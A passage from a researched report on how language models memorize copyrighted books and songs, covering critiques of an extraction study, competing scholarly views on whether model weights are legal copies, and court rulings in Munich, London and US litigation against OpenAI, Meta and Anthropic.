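This is good evidence that the summaries did not produce the long runs, though Cooper had never suggested that they did. It is weaker evidence about the short runs, because the test uses only the longest match for each excerpt, whereas coverage adds up all the matches. The correlation could also be close to zero if nearly every summary reveals enough to produce a few five-word matches.

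The same problem affects another of the paper's findings. The three models' coverage scores are strongly correlated across books, at 0.90 or higher. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to shared training data, which may well be right, but the models also worked from the same summaries, and a summary that reveals a lot would raise all three scores.

#### The missing control

Cooper's third objection is that the team never ran the whole procedure on books the models could not have seen, such as novels published after their training. The paper has other controls. In one, the researchers did the additional training on machine-written stories instead of real novels, then tested the models, including GPT-4o, on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

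| Additional training | Five-word coverage | Longest run in one output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 18 words |
| Machine-written stories | 19.4% | 18 words |
| Novels by another author | 72.3% | 425 words |

Liu and colleagues describe the result with machine-written stories as "near-zero extraction". Cooper replies that they cannot treat 19.4 percent as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main results. The last column supports the team's broader claim better than the coverage figures do, since the longest run didn't change until the additional training used real novels. The results for the other two models fit that claim less well, because Gemini still produced a run of 64 words and DeepSeek one of 90 after training on the machine-written stories.

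The current version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers compared each of 30 books with the models' outputs for three unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1 percent, against 35.2 percent when they compared the same 30 books with the outputs meant for them. (Comparing the published texts of two unrelated books gave 0.9 percent.) Common phrases could therefore account for at most about a third of the average score on these books.

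That something could be memorization, hints in the summaries, or both. A summary of one novel doesn't give the model the names and events of another, so this control removes both the hints and the memorization. Testing on a new novel would separate the two, because the model would have a summary of the book but would not have memorized its text.

#### Cost and usable copies

Cooper also disputes the suggestion that readers could use the method to avoid paying for books. The experiments generated more than 24,000 books' worth of text, and Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part alone cost at least $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. The matching words are scattered through generated text that isn't in the original. A reader would need the original to write the summaries, find the matching words and put them in order. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, generated the Harry Potter novel in sequence from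 its opening words.

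## Whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized

Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words. Scholars have given three different answers to whether this makes the model a copy of the novel under copyright law, and courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions about other models.

### Three answers

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if a model produces pages of a novel that were not in the prompt, those pages must have come from the weights. The weights are stored unchanged on a drive, and a computer can turn them back into readable text. That meets the statutory definition of a copy, so in their view, once training ends, a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized, even if nobody ever prompts it. They express no opinion on how courts should decide the pending cases.

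The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times* for a similar argument by suggesting that it sue a toothpick company, because a toothpick's length, measured from exactly the right point and converted to binary and then to English, would spell out that day's lead article. But the instructions for finding that point would have to contain about as much information as the article, whereas a prompt can be far shorter than the text it retrieves from a model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, draw the same contrast between a model and Microsoft Word, which can produce any novel if someone types it in.

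Lemley and Cooper nonetheless expect courts to be more selective than Cooper's earlier essay was, and predict that a court will find a copy only where someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They begin with a flaw in the US statute, which says a work is fixed when its embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author". Taken literally, this means that an unauthorized copy is not a copy, and nobody could infringe by making one. Courts have ignored the problem, but it means that the wording alone can't settle a new kind of case.

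Few precedents deal with works that vary. One appeals court held that a garden was not fixed because it keeps growing and changing, a ruling Lemley and Cooper think went too far. Another held that new map files for a video game infringed because they called up artwork stored in the game. No court has considered *No Man's Sky*, a game that generates each planet when the player arrives, but Lemley and Cooper expect a judge would not treat unvisited planets as already fixed in the game.

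Lemley and Cooper apply this reasoning to books. Llama 3.1 70B produces the Harry Potter novel on every run with the same prompt and settings, which is close enough to a stored program that a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. Given the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, the same model wrote a different story about the book's hero, although the prompt had not named him. The model had learned something from the book, but Lemley and Cooper do not think it contains a copy in any meaningful legal sense.

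The difficult cases are passages that a model produces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper lean towards saying that these are not copies. If a model produces a passage from a book once in a thousand tries, nobody would say that the other 999 texts were already stored in it, so it seems odd to say so of the one that matches. They also give the counterargument that the matching text might have a probability of one in a thousand and each of the others one in a hundred million, which would make the match 100,000 times more likely than any of the others. Beam search, which doesn't rely on chance, will also often find such a passage in a single run.

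Beam search is a serious problem for their test because the same weights could count as a copy under one decoding procedure and not under another, or become a copy when someone publishes a better extraction method. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will change with the research, and they call the result unsatisfying as policy. They would prefer a rule that depends only on whether the model generates infringing output, but they doubt that Congress would improve the Act by reopening it.

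Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that extraction doesn't show that a model is a copy. They accept that a trained model encodes information about its training data, but say that copyright has been concerned with whether people can retrieve a work. An encrypted PDF holds as much information as an ordinary one, but it is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key. Opening a PDF takes standard software, whereas extraction is unreliable and depends on what the researcher already knows. Cooper's team, for example, extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by giving the model other passages from the book. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain activity, which doesn't show that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

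Lemley and Cooper reply that training puts memorized text in the weights, and that a prompt affects only whether the text becomes visible. They also reject the comparison with brain scans, because there a separate system, itself trained on images, fills in what the signal lacks, whereas in extraction the model under study generates the text itself. They have some sympathy for a rule that covers only outputs, but doubt that it is current US law, since courts have protected unpublished letters, which communicated nothing to the public.

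The encrypted PDF example shows that Haviv and colleagues are closer to Lemley and Cooper than either side suggests, because for both the answer depends on whether the work can be retrieved. They disagree about how much help the person retrieving it may have. The objection about prompts has some force for *Gatsby*, but much less for the Harry Potter novel, because retrieving that text with a few opening words and a standard decoding procedure is close to opening a file. Cooper and Grimmelmann differ from both because they treat ease of extraction only as evidence of memorization. If the probability of extracting a passage is high enough to rule out coincidence, they would consider the passage memorized and the model a copy of it, even if extraction takes a thousand attempts.

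Both sides cite Nicholas Carlini's 2025 essay, *What My Privacy Papers (Don't) Have to Say About Copyright and Generative AI*. Haviv and colleagues use it to show that extraction attacks were designed to find leaks of personal information, don't measure average behavior, and produce lower bounds. Lemley and Cooper quote Carlini's conclusion that "sometimes, models directly output text or images that they were trained on". These points are compatible, because a worst-case attack can prove that a model has memorized something without showing how often ordinary users see copied text.

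### The judgments in Munich and London

In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025), LG München I, a regional court in Munich, ruled on the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA is a society that manages music rights. The lyrics were in the training data for OpenAI's models 4 and 4o.

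GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for each song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus or a particular verse. The chatbot did not search the web. In some tests, the lawyers used custom versions whose instructions described the chatbot as an expert in song lyrics. OpenAI objected that these instructions had biased the model and that nearly all the outputs were inaccurate inventions. It also argued that nobody could identify any set of data in the model that embodied a song.

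The court held that it could establish memorization by comparing the original lyrics with the output of a simple prompt. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. German law requires a work to be physically fixed in a form that people can perceive at least indirectly. The court found that the models met this requirement even though training had broken the lyrics into parameters, and that nobody had to identify a separate record for each song. A legal exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works to analyse them, covered the preparation of training data but not the copies in the model.

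Haviv and colleagues say the court relied heavily on computer science research, but for these nine songs the decisive evidence was the comparison of the chatbot's output with the lyrics. Although that comparison had no negative control, the prompts contained little more than a title, so they could not have supplied the lyrics. The evidence is weaker where the chatbot returned only fragments, as OpenAI said it had for "Männer" and one other song.

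The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. It said a user who provoked a copy could be responsible instead, but that asking simple questions about a song was not provocation. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, disclose its revenue from them, and pay damages in an amount still to be set. An appeal is pending before Munich's higher regional court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges also mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was expected to clarify the underlying rules.

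On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno over six compositions. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), that judgment also covers memorization and isn't final either.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also decided in November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty's claim was for secondary infringement, so it had to show that the model was itself an "infringing copy" brought into the UK. After hearing technical experts, the judge found that the weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and that each image has only a limited effect on them. Getty had generated images bearing its trademark using prompts that imitated the exact wording and structure of its own captions. Haviv and colleagues say the court recognized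 this reliance on prior knowledge as a limitation.

The Munich and London courts reached different results partly because they had different evidence. GEMA had outputs matching nine particular works, whereas the London court made a general finding about what the weights do with billions of images. That finding is consistent with the small number of images that Carlini's team extracted from an early version of Stable Diffusion. But the courts also seem to disagree about the law. The Munich judges did not require a separate record of the work, so the absence of stored pixels would probably not have decided the case there.

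### Why US courts have not answered the question

*Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both decided in California in 2025, held that training language models on books was fair use. Neither decided whether a model is a copy of a book it has memorized. Both concerned the copies that the companies made for training. Lemley and Cooper point out that defendants in such cases admit making these copies and defend them as fair use.

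The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* argued that Llama itself infringed because it could not function without information taken from their books, which they said made it a derivative work, meaning an adaptation like a translation or a film version. The judge called this "nonsensical". US courts generally require a derivative work to be substantially similar to the original, and a model is not similar to a book merely because a developer trained it on the book. A claim that a model has memorized a particular novel is much narrower, and the ruling doesn't exclude it.

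*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, as quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, says that a key factor in both cases was the lack of evidence that the models' outputs reproduced the books. The quoted paper suggests that regurgitated text could supply that evidence, because readers might use it in place of the originals.

The Copyright Office had gone further in its May 2025 report. According to Lemley and Cooper, it reasoned that because weights are fixed in a tangible medium, anything they contain is also a fixed copy. This is close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's position, but Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case to support it.

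Even if a US court agreed with the Office, the developer would not necessarily lose. Lemley and Cooper think the copy in the weights could be fair use for much the same reasons as the training, especially if it never reaches a user. But companies sell access to the model, not to the training data, and the Supreme Court has recently given more weight to commercial purpose. A court might also treat a copy that nobody can practically retrieve as too trivial to infringe, although no court has yet applied that doctrine to a model.

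### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The largest pending test is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to rule without a trial on whether training was fair use and on related claims. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that on 6 November Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders to the case. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

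The *Times* raised memorization in its original complaint, alleging that each GPT model embodies "many unauthorized copies or derivatives of Times Works". OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models learn from works rather than reproducing them. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model could contain copies of some works and only learn from others.

Most of the argument is about fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights-holders' group supporting the plaintiffs, organizes its brief around the purpose of training, the market for licences and the use of pirated books, with no heading on memorization. OpenAI has quoted 20 of the briefs in its favor, including one from the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Several of the briefs argue against "market dilution", the theory that large amounts of AI-generated work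 could harm authors even if none of it copies them.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, supports neither side in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that courts should judge how transformative a use is by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions", and he cites the 200-book study in that part of the brief. Under this approach, a novel that researchers recover from raw weights would presumably matter little if a product's users never see it.

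Authors Alliance, which filed a brief supporting OpenAI, argues in *On Memorization* that a regurgitated passage doesn't compete with the book it came from, any more than a snippet in Google Books does. This argument is persuasive for isolated passages but harder to apply to a downloadable model that produces a whole novel in order, although the group also cites cases in which courts found that copying entire works was fair use.

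In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a separate suit about song lyrics, the plaintiff music publishers quoted a statement in an internal Anthropic report that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT".

### Class actions and the destruction of models

Models memorize some books far more than others, which weakens the arguments of both sides. If a model reproduces a novel, its developer can't truthfully say that its models store no copies, but that novel doesn't prove that the model has memorized other authors' books. For example, Richard Kadrey is the lead plaintiff against Meta, but the best-known extraction from a Meta model is of a book by J. K. Rowling, and the same procedure failed on Kadrey's own book.

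This is a particular problem for class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many whose claims raise the same questions. A court may be able to decide for every author at once whether a developer copied books into a training set, but it has to decide separately for each book and each model whether the model is a copy. Cooper's team used more than a year of GPU computing time to test about 0.1 percent of Books3, so testing the whole collection the same way would take roughly a thousand times as much. The publishers in the New York litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo.

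If a US court found that a model was an infringing copy, it could order the model's destruction as well as damages. The *Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work. Lemley and Cooper think there are good reasons for a court to refuse. A narrower order to delete only the memorized works may be impossible to carry out, because nobody knows how to remove information completely from a trained model, and attempts can damage its other abilities. OpenAI told the Munich court that an injunction against copies in the model would force it to close its service in Germany.

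The consequences would be worse for developers that release their weights. Each download would create another copy of every memorized book, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers makes far fewer copies. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for that difference but think it follows from a strict reading of the law.

### The researchers' own interests

Several people who produce and interpret this evidence have ties to the companies involved. Lemley and Cooper disclose that Lemley has represented the defendants in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*, an artists' suit over image generators, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. Their conclusions don't consistently favor his former clients. The strongest example of a copy in their article is a Meta model, but their emphasis on differences between works would help a defendant resist a class action.

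Cooper became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, a defendant in the *Times* suit, after completing the essay with Grimmelmann but before its official publication. In the essay, Cooper and Grimmelmann thank Google DeepMind's legal department for extensive discussions. In April 2024, shortly after they posted the preprint, Bloomberg reported that advocates were urging a law journal to disclose ties to Microsoft and Google.

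Plaintiffs also have an interest in which research gains acceptance, as they showed when they asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. In the September 2026 critique of that paper, Cooper wrote that she was stepping back from new work in the area.
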